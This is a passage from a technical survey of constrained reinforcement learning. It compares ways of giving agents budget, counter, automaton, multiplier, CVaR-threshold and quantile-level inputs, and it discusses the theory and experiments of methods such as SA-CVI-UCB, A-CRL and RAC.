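The only experiment with a budget gives a simulated car a limited amount of fuel, which falls in proportion to how hard the car accelerates or brakes, so the budget isn't a whole-number counter. Most of the baselines learned nothing. CPO matched LICRA in some runs but was slower and less consistent. Mguni and colleagues present these results only as a graph and didn't test LICRA with the fuel level hidden.

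LICRA's main results come from tasks where the cost of acting is part of the reward and there is no budget input. For example, the version that uses PPO for both policies scored 2.63 on a driving task, compared with 0.24 for ordinary PPO. These results support separating the decision to act from the choice of action, but they don't test the counter.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) also uses a rounded budget input. The agent receives its limit as an English sentence, such as one allowing it to walk on lava up to five times. One network predicts from the text which objects are hazardous and how often the agent may touch them. The policy then receives the cost so far minus that limit. In the robot tasks, this is a single number, rounded down. In the grid tasks, the same number appears in every visible square that contains a hazard,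 and all other squares contain zero. When the agent has used exactly its limit, the grid input is therefore all zeros, as it is when no hazards are in view. A separate hazard map allows the network to distinguish these two cases.

Yang and colleagues trained the policy with PCPO, a variant of CPO that first improves reward and then moves the policy back towards the constraint. In their ablation on the grid tasks, the full model earned 5.12% more reward on average and had 2.22% fewer violations than versions with parts removed. Removing the hazard map raised violations by 66.67%, so the map matters, but the small average gains don't show how much the budget input contributes.

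### Inputs from an automaton

A counter is a simple case of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads a sequence of symbols. With whole-number costs and a budget of 5, the counter is a chain of six states, for total costs 0 to 5, followed by a violation state. Other automata can track patterns that a total can't represent, such as moving left, right, left and right again.

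*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019; also listed as *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes*) converts each step of an episode into a symbol, uses the symbol to update an automaton, and assigns a cost to the automaton's new state. The agent receives this state as a one-hot vector, which a small trainable layer compresses to about log₂ of its length so that the network can learn to treat some automaton states alike.

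Quint and colleagues' closest test to an accumulated-cost bucket limits the total effort of a simulated robot arm's joints. The automaton can hold only a finite number of values, so they round the effort and track an approximate sum. Giving PPO the automaton state as an input, without any penalty, left violations almost unchanged, at 0.59 per episode compared with 0.61 for ordinary PPO. Adding the smallest penalty they tried cut violations to 0.02. As in Sauté RL's ablation, the agent had no reason to behave differently until the reward depended on the added input. They didn't test the same penalties without the input on this task, so it is unclear whether the penalty alone would have been enough.

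The Safety Gym experiments do isolate the input, because both versions use PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 25. The version with the automaton state incurred less cost over the whole of training on 11 of 12 tasks. Performance at the end of training was more mixed. The following figures are fractions of unconstrained PPO's return and cost:

| Task | Return with the input | Return without it | Final cost with the input | Final cost without it |
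|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.427 | 0.925 |
| PointPush2 | 0.938 | 0.670 | 0.173 | 0.295 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.295 | 0.475 |
| CarButton2 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.009 |

Quint and colleagues count the input as the better choice on 6 tasks. This matches their figures if cost means the total over training. If it means cost at the end of training, the count is 4.

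The automaton in these tasks sorts the strongest reading from the hazard sensors into one of ten levels; it doesn't track accumulated cost. The network already receives those readings as real numbers, so the extra input adds little or no information about the past. The improvement suggests that discrete levels can make a quantity easier for PPO to use even when the network already has it in continuous form. Whether this also holds for accumulated cost is an open question, particularly since the levels here supplemented the continuous readings rather than replacing them.

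An automaton can also show where a safety edge belongs. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) describes a method that finds the automaton states from which the task can no longer succeed, then finds every transition into them. This gives each remaining state a condition that the agent must not break. In the chain for a budget of 5, only the state for a cost of 5 has a transition into the violation state, so the method would recover the "5 reached" indicator. However, because it examines the automaton and not the environment, it wouldn't find that the robot above needs three units to enter the passage, whereas Castellano and colleagues' recursion would.

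### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to train PPO, TRPO or CPO on the same task with buckets of accumulated cost and then with a continuous budget input. The existing studies change too much else to isolate the effect of using buckets. LICRA adds a second policy, Yang and colleagues add a network that interprets text, and the automaton in Safety Gym tracks distance to hazards. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because the loss from using buckets depends on where their edges are.

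A fair comparison would give both agents the same reward and penalty and let both observe the time step. It would also need bucket edges chosen before anyone knew the best policy, because placing the edge at 5 in the ten-step task gives the agent most of the solution.

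## A signed record of violations with a smooth penalty

The budgets, counters and buckets described so far reset with each episode, but some tasks have no episodes. For example, a radio transmitter may have to keep its average delay below a limit while using as little power as possible, for as long as it is switched on. Its total delay grows without end and would eventually exceed any fixed budget, so the limit applies to the long-run average.

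*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) presents a method for such tasks called SA-CVI-UCB (state-augmented clipped value iteration with upper confidence bound). The method stores its values in a table rather than a neural network. The paper's main result is a theorem about how fast the method learns.

Let c be the cost of a step, between 0 and 1, and let b be the average cost per step that the limit allows. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities and acts for T steps. Two totals measure its performance:

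- **Regret** is the sum of J* − r over all T steps, where J* is the best long-run average reward of any memoryless policy that meets the limit.
- **Cumulative violation** is the sum of c − b over all T steps.

If both totals grow more slowly than T, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation per step shrink towards zero. For instance, a total violation of √T is about 179 after 32,000 steps, or about 0.006 per step.

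Since J* comes from a memoryless policy, the agent can match J* in the long run without a record of past cost. The record helps during learning, when the agent makes mistakes and has to make up for them later.

### A debt that the agent can repay

The record z starts at 0 and changes by c − b at each step. Yu and colleagues use the same letter as Sauté RL but reverse the sign, so a high z means the agent has exceeded its budget. With b = 0.5, four steps that cost 1, 1, 0 and 0 take z to 0.5, 1, 0.5 and back to 0. A remaining budget could not recover like this because it only shrinks.

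Unused cost allowance doesn't expire either. The method doesn't penalise z below zero, so an agent with z = −100 can exceed the cost limit by a total of 100 before it incurs any penalty.

A signed total suits power or delay, where only the average matters, but it can hide long periods of violation. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) also considers a stricter measure for episodic tasks, called hard violation. It adds up the excess from episodes in which the policy's expected cost is above the limit and ignores the slack in the others. If expected cost is 5 above the limit in one episode and 5 below it in the next, the signed total is 0 and the hard violation is 5. The guarantee for SA-CVI-UCB covers only the signed total.

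### The Huber potential

SA-CVI-UCB trains on the reward

r̃ = r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the record after the step. The function Φ is a Huber potential, which is flat below zero, then curves upwards, and finally becomes a straight line:

- Φ(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0.
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) if 0 < z ≤ W.
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z > W.

Λ is the steepest slope, and W is the value of z at which Φ reaches it. With Λ = 2 and W = 10, Φ(4) = 1.6 and Φ(5) = 2.5, so moving from 4 to 5 costs the agent 0.9. Moving back from 5 to 4 earns it 0.9. The table compares this with a quadratic potential, z²/10 for all positive z:

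| Change in z | Huber penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 14 to 15 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 to 1,001 | 2 | 200.1 |

The penalties and refunds telescope because each intermediate value of Φ is added once and subtracted once. If z goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and back to 2, the penalties are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0.4, or Φ(2). Over the whole run, the agent's total reshaped reward is therefore its ordinary reward minus Φ of the final record, regardless of how the record reached that value.

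The slope of Φ works like a Lagrange multiplier. It is Λz/W between 0 and W, so at z = 4 in the example, each extra unit of cost adds a penalty of about 0.8. An ordinary multiplier with a step size of Λ/W = 0.2 would rise at the same rate in that range, but it stops at zero and doesn't record any further slack, while z does. The agent can also account for how its actions will change the slope, whereas a Lagrangian agent plans as if its multiplier were fixed.

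### Choosing the slope and the width

With a gradual penalty, the agent can benefit from running up some debt. If each extra unit of cost brings in 0.8 of extra reward, overspending increases the agent's net reward until z reaches about 4, where the slope of the penalty is also 0.8. The debt then stays near 4, and its effect on the average vanishes as the run gets longer. But the slope never exceeds 2, so if each extra unit brought in 2.5, overspending would always increase net reward and z would grow without limit.

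Λ therefore has to exceed the optimal multiplier λ*, which is the most reward the agent could gain per unit of extra cost. Yu and colleagues assume that some policy has an average cost at least γ below the limit. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching to that policy gives up at most 1 in reward per step and lowers the average cost by at least γ, so λ* is at most 1/γ. They set Λ to 2/γ, which is at least twice λ*.

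The ceiling on the slope keeps the reshaped reward within a fixed range. With a quadratic potential, the penalty for a single step can grow with T, and so can the errors in the agent's value estimates. A sudden cut-off such as Sauté RL's would be worse here because the record starts at zero. The first step with above-average cost would trigger the full penalty, even though the agent could easily make up for it later.

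The curved part of Φ limits the loss caused by random variation in z. Even under the best policy, z fluctuates, typically by about √H over H steps. If the penalty started at full slope as soon as z became positive, these fluctuations could cause a loss of about Λ√H. On the curved part, upward and downward movements mostly cancel, and the expected loss is only about ΛH/W. A larger W reduces this loss but lets the agent carry more debt. SA-CVI-UCB divides the run into √T planning blocks of √T steps each and sets W to √T. The expected loss is then about Λ per block, and both the total loss and the tolerated debt are of order √T.

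### Planning in blocks

At the start of each block, the algorithm makes a new plan:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from what the agent has observed so far.
2. Working backwards from the end of the block, it estimates the value of each action in every combination of state and z. It adds a bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.
3. For each value of z, it lowers the highest state values so that no two states differ by more than a fixed amount.

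The agent then takes the highest-valued action at each step until the block ends. Neither the environment nor z resets between blocks. The bonus raises the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, so the agent tries them. The clipping in step 3 matters because errors in the estimated probabilities have a larger effect when the values of different states are far apart. Without clipping, the proof would have to allow for differences as large as the block length.

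### Why the proof works better with the constraint in the state

The PD-LSCVI-UCB algorithm in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) also plans in blocks and clips its values, but it uses a changing multiplier. After each block, it adjusts the multiplier in proportion to the violation in that block, which can be as large as H. Each adjustment changes the reward function and therefore all the values the agent is trying to learn.

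In the proof, these adjustments contribute an error of order √(HT). Cutting an endless task into blocks contributes another error of order T/H, because each plan covers only its own block. Longer blocks increase the first error and reduce the second, so the best compromise is a block length of H = T^(1/3), which makes both errors of order T^(2/3). In SA-CVI-UCB, the reward is a fixed function of the state, z and the action, so the first error disappears. Blocks can then be √T steps long, which reduces the second error to order √T. For T = 32,000, the error falls from about 1,008 to 179, ignoring constants.

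Adding z to the state makes the table much larger, but learning it doesn't take more data, because the agent knows what each action costs and can calculate the next z exactly. The agent has to learn only the original transition probabilities, which don't depend on z. If it tries an action when z = 3, it learns just as much about that action at every other value of z.

Regret in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* depends logarithmically on budget levels because of the same kind of knowledge. There, costs are random and the agent has to learn their distribution, whereas in SA-CVI-UCB the agent knows the costs from the start.

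These steps show that regret plus Φ(z) is at most of order √T at the end of the run. This bounds regret, because Φ is never negative, but bounding z takes a further argument. An agent could in principle exceed its budget heavily and earn so much extra reward that its regret became very negative, leaving room for a large Φ(z). Yu, Baek and Lee's duality theorem rules this out by showing that exceeding the budget can't earn more than about λ* in extra reward per unit of extra cost. Since Λ is at least twice λ*, the penalty for a large z would outweigh the extra reward, so z must also be of order √T.

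### The guarantee and its price

SA-CVI-UCB is the first efficient algorithm in this setting whose regret and cumulative violation are both, with high probability, at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T for both. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) had already achieved √T, but with an algorithm that requires solving a planning problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The paper's efficient algorithm, like PD-LSCVI-UCB, reached only T^(2/3).

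The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, and known, deterministic rewards and costs. The environment must be weakly communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good. An optimal memoryless policy must exist, with the same long-run averages from every starting state. The algorithm also requires the values of T, the safety margin γ, and how much the starting state can affect total reward and cost under the optimal policy. A designer would rarely know the last of these in advance.

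The table is also very large. The theorem uses values of z from −2T to 2T in steps of 1/√T, which gives about 4T^1.5 values, or 23 million for T = 32,000. Rounding to this grid shifts the final record by at most √T/2. With S states and A actions, the running time is of order S²A·T^2.5. For 8 states and 2 actions, that is about 2 × 10¹³ operations, ignoring constant factors.

The constants in the bound are large too. For a problem of this size, the explicit regret bound in the proof is more than 12 million, even with the most favourable values of γ and the other unknowns. Regret can't exceed 32,000 over 32,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a run of that length, though it does describe how regret grows over much longer runs.

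### One small test

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on one problem with 8 states and 2 actions. The agent moves along a chain of six states, then passes through one of two end states before starting again. Restated in terms of cost, one action is free and the other costs 1, both end states cost 1, and the average cost must be at most 0.3. In the first three states only the costly action earns a reward, and in the next three only the free one does. Always choosing the free action gives an average cost of about 0.16, while the policy with the highest reward averages about 0.61. To earn the most reward within the limit, the agent therefore has to choose the costly action some of the time.

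Each method ran 10 times for 32,000 steps. The baselines were PD-LSCVI-UCB, the efficient algorithm of Chen, Jain and Luo, an earlier multiplier method, and random actions. SA-CVI-UCB's regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, T, and both were lower than PD-LSCVI-UCB's. The earlier multiplier method's violation grew in proportion to T.

Violation also rose steadily under Chen, Jain and Luo's algorithm, which earned more reward than the best policy within the limit. This doesn't contradict the algorithm's T^(2/3) guarantee. It lets the agent exceed the limit by a fixed amount in each block, so violation rises steadily within a run. The blocks here were only 7 steps long. With a larger T, they would be longer and the excess per step would be smaller.

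The grid spacing in the experiment was 0.1/18, or about 0.0056, slightly finer than the theorem requires. Each step changes z by either −0.3 or 0.7, and both are exact multiples of this spacing, so there was no rounding error. A spacing of 0.1 would also have been exact, with an eighteenth as many values. In most real tasks, costs won't be exact multiples of such a coarse spacing.

The experiment also used a much smaller exploration bonus than the one in the theorem. It left out a constant and a logarithmic factor that together come to at least 5.8 here, and it used a smaller clipping range. Yu and colleagues multiplied the bonus by values between 0.1 and 10, with three runs each. They reported slower-than-linear growth in both regret and violation only for multipliers up to 1, so the proof does not cover the version that performed well.

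The comparison with PD-LSCVI-UCB does not isolate the effect of the record either. The two algorithms also differ in block length and in how they estimate values, and PD-LSCVI-UCB's bonus was at least twice as large. A comparison with a version of SA-CVI-UCB with z hidden, or with a different potential, would have been more informative.

None of this shows how a neural network would perform with the same input and reward. The algorithm calculates a value for every combination of state and z, while PPO or SAC would have to generalise from the combinations it had visited. In a run without resets, z can also drift far outside the range the network has been trained on.

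Even a much simpler approximation removes the theoretical advantage. Yu and colleagues consider replacing the table with linear functions of known features. The estimate at one value of z then depends on separately fitted estimates at every value that z could reach in the next step. A coarser grid reduces this dependence but increases the rounding error. The best compromise is a spacing of T^(−1/3), which brings the bounds on regret and violation back to T^(2/3), the same as for PD-LSCVI-UCB with its changing multiplier.

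## Multipliers and risk levels as inputs

The penalty that Yu and colleagues use works like a Lagrange multiplier that rises and falls with past violations. A policy can also receive the multiplier λ itself as an input, which ordinary Lagrangian policies never do. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach and keeps updating λ after training, while the agent acts.

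### A multiplier that keeps changing

Their algorithm, A-CRL, trains one policy π(a | s, λ) for a whole range of multipliers. It draws values of λ at random, holds each one fixed, and trains the agent on the reward r − λ(c − b), where b is the average cost per step that the limit allows. Any standard algorithm can solve this problem. After training, the agent acts in blocks of T₀ steps and applies the usual multiplier rule at the end of each block:

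λ ← max(0, λ + η(c̄ − b)),

where c̄ is the average cost in the block and η is a step size. (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues set minimum levels for extra rewards rather than limits on costs, which reverses the signs.)

With b = 0.5, η = 0.2 and blocks of one step, six steps might go as follows. The signed record is the running total of c − b.

| Step | Cost | Signed record | λ | λ/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
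| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

λ is η times the total violation since λ was last zero, so the allowance left unused in the first two steps does not offset later violations.

In an endless version of the ten-step task with fixed costs and the same b and η, acting is worth 1 − λ, so the best policy acts when λ is below 1 and waits when it is above. We assume it also waits at exactly 1. Each action raises λ by 0.1 and each wait lowers it by 0.1. The agent therefore acts ten times in a row, reaches λ = 1, and then alternates between waiting and acting. Its average cost approaches 0.5, and it never has to randomise.

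The first ten steps leave an excess cost of 5 that the agent never offsets. In a long run this hardly affects the average. But if the task ended after ten steps with a budget of 5, the agent's total cost would be 10. The multiplier suits limits on long-run averages but is a poor substitute for the remaining budget in a short episode.

### The monitoring example

In the ten-step task, the right fixed multiplier makes every policy equally good, so the agent can't use it to choose between them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same problem in a task with two requirements. An agent moves between a centre and two posts. From the centre it must go to a post, where it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time at each post and as much of the rest as possible at the centre.

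One optimal policy tosses a coin at every step, which gives each place exactly a third of the agent's time. To find a policy with fixed weights, suppose that a step at the centre is worth 1 and a step at each post is worth λ₁ or λ₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the centre every other step. That leaves half its time for the posts, which need two thirds.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays at that post for good.
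- If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same.

No fixed choice of weights singles out a policy that meets the requirements. Switching between weights works because each λ rises while the agent is away from the corresponding post and falls while the agent is there. In a run of 1,000 blocks of ten steps, the A-CRL agent changed abruptly from always leaving the first post to always staying as λ₁ passed 1. Neither behaviour meets the requirements, but the agent spent a third of the whole run at the first post.

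Ordinary Lagrangian training also switches back and forth in this task, but the network has to relearn the right behaviour each time. In one run, the policy did not change until about 8,000 blocks after λ₁ passed 1. Meanwhile λ₁ kept growing, which made the temporary violation larger.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an A-CRL agent's long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible gap between a step's cost and b. In the endless ten-step task, B is 0.5 and the bound is 0.025. A larger η would reduce the initial excess but loosen this bound.

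The proof assumes that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, that the average cost in a block is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost, and that the agent has the best policy for every λ. A neural network only approximates these best policies. The phrase "with probability one" applies to the average over an endless run, so the theorem doesn't give an almost-sure constraint on each episode. The theorem also covers only an agent that keeps updating λ. Freezing λ at any point can leave the agent with a policy that violates the limit.

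The larger test requires the agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. This is a fairly easy test, because the requirements take up only half the agent's time and there is no other reward to sacrifice. It also has no baseline for comparison.

### Sharing one limit among many agents

*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) uses the oscillation of the multipliers to make several agents alternate between tasks. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies the method to buildings that share a cap on average electricity use. Each building decides how much to draw from the grid and from its battery, and it can postpone demand.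 The cap is the only link between the buildings, because one building's actions don't affect another's state.

Each building keeps its own λ. After every step it compares its grid use with an equal share of the cap, updates λ by the rule above, and then moves λ towards the average of its neighbours' values. A second multiplier, which the buildings don't share, keeps postponed demand from piling up.

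The averaging matters because an equal share is too little for a building with high demand. In the main test, two of the seven buildings had twice the demand of the others. Without averaging, the multipliers for those two buildings climbed to the maximum of 15. Total use stayed below the cap, but only because demand was repeatedly postponed.

With averaging, all ten runs met a cap of 27% of peak demand. Average use was 44.89 kWh against a limit of 47.14 kWh. Energy cost 0.086% more than with a central controller that adjusted a single λ using information from every building. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained two policies, one for each level of demand, in a total of 27 minutes. They used the same two policies in simulations with up to 1,000 buildings.

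Postponed demand stayed stable with caps of 30%, 40% and 50%, but grew without bound with a cap of 20%. A-CRL can change the cap, b, after training because b only adds a constant, λb, to the training reward at each λ, which doesn't affect the best action. The cap matters only in the update rule.

For comparison, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained 414 PPO policies with different fixed pairs of multipliers. Only 7 met the cap without letting postponed demand grow. They take this as evidence that the policy needs the multipliers as inputs, but it is better evidence that good multipliers are hard to guess, since ordinary Lagrangian training would have adjusted them. The 7 successes also show that some fixed multipliers work here, unlike in the monitoring example.

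### Limiting the worst episodes

A limit on average cost allows a few disastrous episodes, and a limit on every episode's cost may rule out almost every policy. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. CVaR is the average cost in the worst fraction q of episodes. With q = 10%, it is the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes in every hundred. At q = 100% it equals the ordinary average, and as q shrinks it approaches the highest possible cost. The tail-risk baseline in Sauté RL's experiments limits CVaR with q = 1%.

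Optimising CVaR is awkward because nobody knows whether an episode belongs to the worst fraction until it ends. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, get around this with an earlier result by Rockafellar and Uryasev. For total cost C,

CVaR = min over s of { s + E[max(0, C − s)] / q }.

The best s is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. For any fixed s, the agent only has to minimise its average excess over s, which it can track by updating s ← (s − c)/γ after each cost c. Sauté RL uses the same update for z. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the best policy needs only the state, the current s and, in a finite episode, the time step.

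A two-step example shows how this works. The first step costs 0 or 4 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 0 or 5 with equal probability. The aim is to minimise the average cost of the worst half of episodes, without discounting. For each starting threshold, the table gives the best choices and the resulting value of the formula:

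| Starting s | Best choice after 0 | Best choice after 4 | Average excess | s + excess/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | Gamble | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | Sure cost | Gamble | 1.75 | 6.5 |
| 5 | Either | Either | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 7 | Either | Sure cost | 0 | 7.0 |

The best starting threshold is 3. If the first step costs nothing, s stays at 3. The sure cost then creates no excess and the gamble creates 1 on average, so the agent takes the sure cost. If the first step costs 4, s falls to −1. Any further cost now counts in full, so the agent takes the gamble, which costs 2.5 on average instead of 3. The worst half of its episodes then cost 4 or 9, an average of 6.5. For an agent that can't tell which first-step cost occurred, that average is 7 however often it gambles.

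This agent gambles after a bad start because only the average cost matters once an episode is certain to be in the worst half. An agent with a hard budget would instead become more careful as its budget ran out. Minimising the CVaR of the remaining cost at each step doesn't solve the problem. After a first cost of 4, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes costs 5, so the agent would choose the sure cost of 3, for a total of 7.

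Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, turn this into a learning algorithm for agents that have a separate objective and a limit on the CVaR of cost. The agent starts each episode with the current threshold and subtracts costs as above. At the end it receives a penalty of λ max(0, −s)/q. The algorithm learns the critic, the starting threshold, the policy and λ together, with the critic changing fastest and λ slowest.

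One version adjusts the starting threshold after each episode. With q = 10%, it raises the threshold by 9 units if total cost reached it and lowers it by 1 unit otherwise. These changes balance when 10% of episodes reach the threshold, which is where the worst tenth begins. Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms, with critics that are linear in known features, converge to locally optimal policies. They also have a simpler algorithm that learns from whole episodes and doesn't give s to the policy. Such a policy can also meet a CVaR limit, but it may do worse than one that sees s, as the two-step example shows.

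*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions* (2023) points out the drawback that a running total of cost makes the state space continuous even when the original task has finitely many states. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still tracks accumulated cost in the state.

*Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (Feinberg and Ding, 2022) adds the tail risk level to the state instead. In the two-step example, all episodes that start with a cost of 4 are in the worst half, so their risk level would become 100% and the agent would minimise the average cost. After a first cost of 0, the level would drop to zero and the agent would minimise the worst-case cost. Both choices are correct here, but in general the algorithm optimises a new risk measure based on this idea rather than ordinary CVaR.

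### Ranking the current episode

In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) present RAC, an algorithm that gives the policy the quantile level of its accumulated cost, a number between 0 and 1. If 80% of the episodes that reach a state under the current policy have accumulated no more cost than this one, the level is 0.8.

They motivate this input by arguing that methods that use a remaining budget can handle only hard limits and limits on the average. That limitation comes from particular algorithms, not from using the remaining budget as an input. Bäuerle and Ott had already shown that a running threshold is enough for CVaR, and Jiang and colleagues built on that line of work by combining accumulated cost with penalties for other kinds of limit. For a fixed policy, the quantile level is a function of the state and the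 accumulated cost, so it can't add any information to them.

To compute the level, RAC needs the distribution of past cost at each state. An ordinary cost critic looks forward and estimates the cost still to come. RAC adds a backward critic, which uses the fact that the cost up to this step equals the cost up to the previous step plus the latest cost. It learns a function that takes a state, an action and a quantile level and returns the corresponding accumulated cost. The agent needs the reverse, so the function has to be easy to invert. The neural version has the form

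cost(τ) = m − h cos(πτ),

where τ is the quantile level, π is the usual constant, and networks compute m and h from the state and action. If m = 5 and h = 4, accumulated cost ranges from 1 to 9 with a median of 5. For an accumulated cost of 7, cos(πτ) = −0.5, so τ = 2/3.

This makes inversion simple, but it also fixes the shape of the distribution. The distribution is always symmetric, with about 20% of episodes in the lowest tenth of the range and another 20% in the highest tenth. In many safety tasks, most episodes have low costs and a few have high costs, so the estimated levels will be wrong. They should still rise with cost, which may be enough for an input. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because h isn't constrained to be positive, although training should push it to be.

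RAC also uses the backward critic to turn the limit on whole episodes into a limit at each state. Suppose the goal is to control the 90th percentile of total cost, and the current episode's accumulated cost is at the 95th percentile. RAC adds the accumulated cost to the predicted future cost at level 1 − 0.95 + 0.90 = 0.95 and penalises the policy if the sum is too high. The sum is an upper bound on the 90th percentile of total cost, so the method tends to be cautious. PPO then updates the policy.

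### What the quantile experiments found

In a small task with ten steps and a limit of 15, Yang, Jin and colleagues searched directly for the best policy with and without the quantile level:

| Limit applies to | Best reward without the level | Best reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all episodes | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Average of the worst half | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 9.40 | 13.93 |

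The input made no difference when the limit applied to the average, as the theorem about memoryless policies predicts, and it helped more as the limit focused on fewer episodes. The trained policies followed the same pattern in a task with a high-cost and a low-cost action. When the limit applied to the worst 10% of episodes, RAC chose the high-cost action less often as the quantile level rose, but the level had almost no effect when the limit applied to the average.

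On Safety Gym, they compared RAC with WCSAC, the form of SAC that limits CVaR. The limit was 25, and each cost below is the average over the worst fraction of 100 test episodes:

| Task | Worst fraction | RAC return | WCSAC return | RAC cost | WCSAC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 90% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 15.9 | 39.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 50% | −3.1 | 2.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 10% | −3.7 | 4.1 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
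| CarGoal1 | 90% | −5.2 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 27.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 50% | −22.5 | 7.0 | 12.3 | 42.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 10% | −28.8 | 5.1 | 13.0 | 46.2 |

RAC met every limit, while WCSAC exceeded all but one. But RAC earned lower returns in every case, and five of its six returns were negative, even though it left at least a fifth of the allowed cost unused. Its policies were safe mainly because they did little of the task. For comparison, the PID-Lagrangian agents in Simmer's experiments earned returns of about 26 and 27 on these tasks, though under the looser limit on average cost.

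Two further tests used hard limits. In a drone simulation, neither RAC nor PPO-Lagrangian ever violated the limit, and their rewards were −28.28 and −29.92, so an agent could be safe here without any memory of cost. Sauté RL violated the limit in every episode with two of three penalty sizes, and with the largest it was safe but its reward was −128. In a task that distributes computing jobs among servers, RAC exceeded the budget in 11.8% of episodes, compared with 46.2% for PPO-Lagrangian and 83% or more for Sauté RL. However, RAC also had the lowest reward of all the methods, at −639 compared with −561 for PPO-Lagrangian.

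RAC differs from these baselines in its critics and constraint as well as its input. No experiment trains it with the quantile level hidden or replaced by accumulated cost, so the source of its caution and safety is unclear.

### Memory, meaning and new limits

The three inputs differ in ways that matter to someone who has to train and use the agent:

| Input | Information about the past | Meaning during training | New limit after training? |
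|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Total violation since λ was last zero | Fixed: the price of a unit of cost | Yes, through the update rule |
| CVaR threshold | Cost so far in this episode, subtracted from a starting value | Fixed, although the starting value changes | Only in some cases |
| Quantile level | Rank of this episode's cost among the policy's own episodes | Changes with the policy | No |

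The quantile level is the hardest of the three to learn from. An accumulated cost of 4 might have a level of 0.2 under a high-cost policy and 0.95 under a low-cost one, so the network receives different inputs for the same situation as training goes on. If every episode's cost is halved, the levels stay the same, although the agent is now much further from the limit. The level also contains no information about the limit, so a new limit requires new training.

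Whether an agent with a CVaR threshold needs further training for a new risk level or limit depends on the objective. If the aim is only to minimise CVaR, an agent that has learned what to do from every starting threshold can switch to a different fraction of episodes without further training. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) solves the problem for all starting thresholds and then chooses one. In the two-step example, dividing the same average excesses by 0.25 instead of 0.5 gives 18, 10, 9 and 7. For the worst quarter of episodes, the agent should therefore start at 7 and choose the sure cost after a bad first step. In Chow and colleagues' version, the penalty also depends on λ. A new limit usually changes λ, and the policy then needs further training unless it also receives λ as an input.

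## Separate networks for avoiding cost

A cost critic is a network that takes a state and an action and estimates either the total future cost or the chance of exceeding the budget, whereas budget inputs, counters and quantile levels summarise costs already incurred. Lagrangian algorithms usually train a cost critic but use it only to compute policy updates. Other methods also use its predictions to reject, replace or devalue individual actions.

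### Predicted cost and remaining budget

Past and future cost are separate pieces of information. A robot at the entrance to a hazardous passage faces the same dangers whether or not it has already hit something, but its remaining budget depends only on the cost it has already incurred. The rule behind Safe SAC's action filter uses both, allowing an action only if its predicted cost is at most the remaining budget z. If the critic predicts a cost of 1.4, the rule allows the action with 2 units of budget left but not with 1.

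This rule doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its budget, because the prediction is usually an average. Suppose the rest of the episode has a 20% chance of costing 7 units and otherwise costs nothing. The average is 1.4, so the rule allows the action when 2 units are left, but one episode in five will exceed the budget. Castellano and colleagues' minimal budgets avoid this problem by using the worst case, which here would require 7 units.

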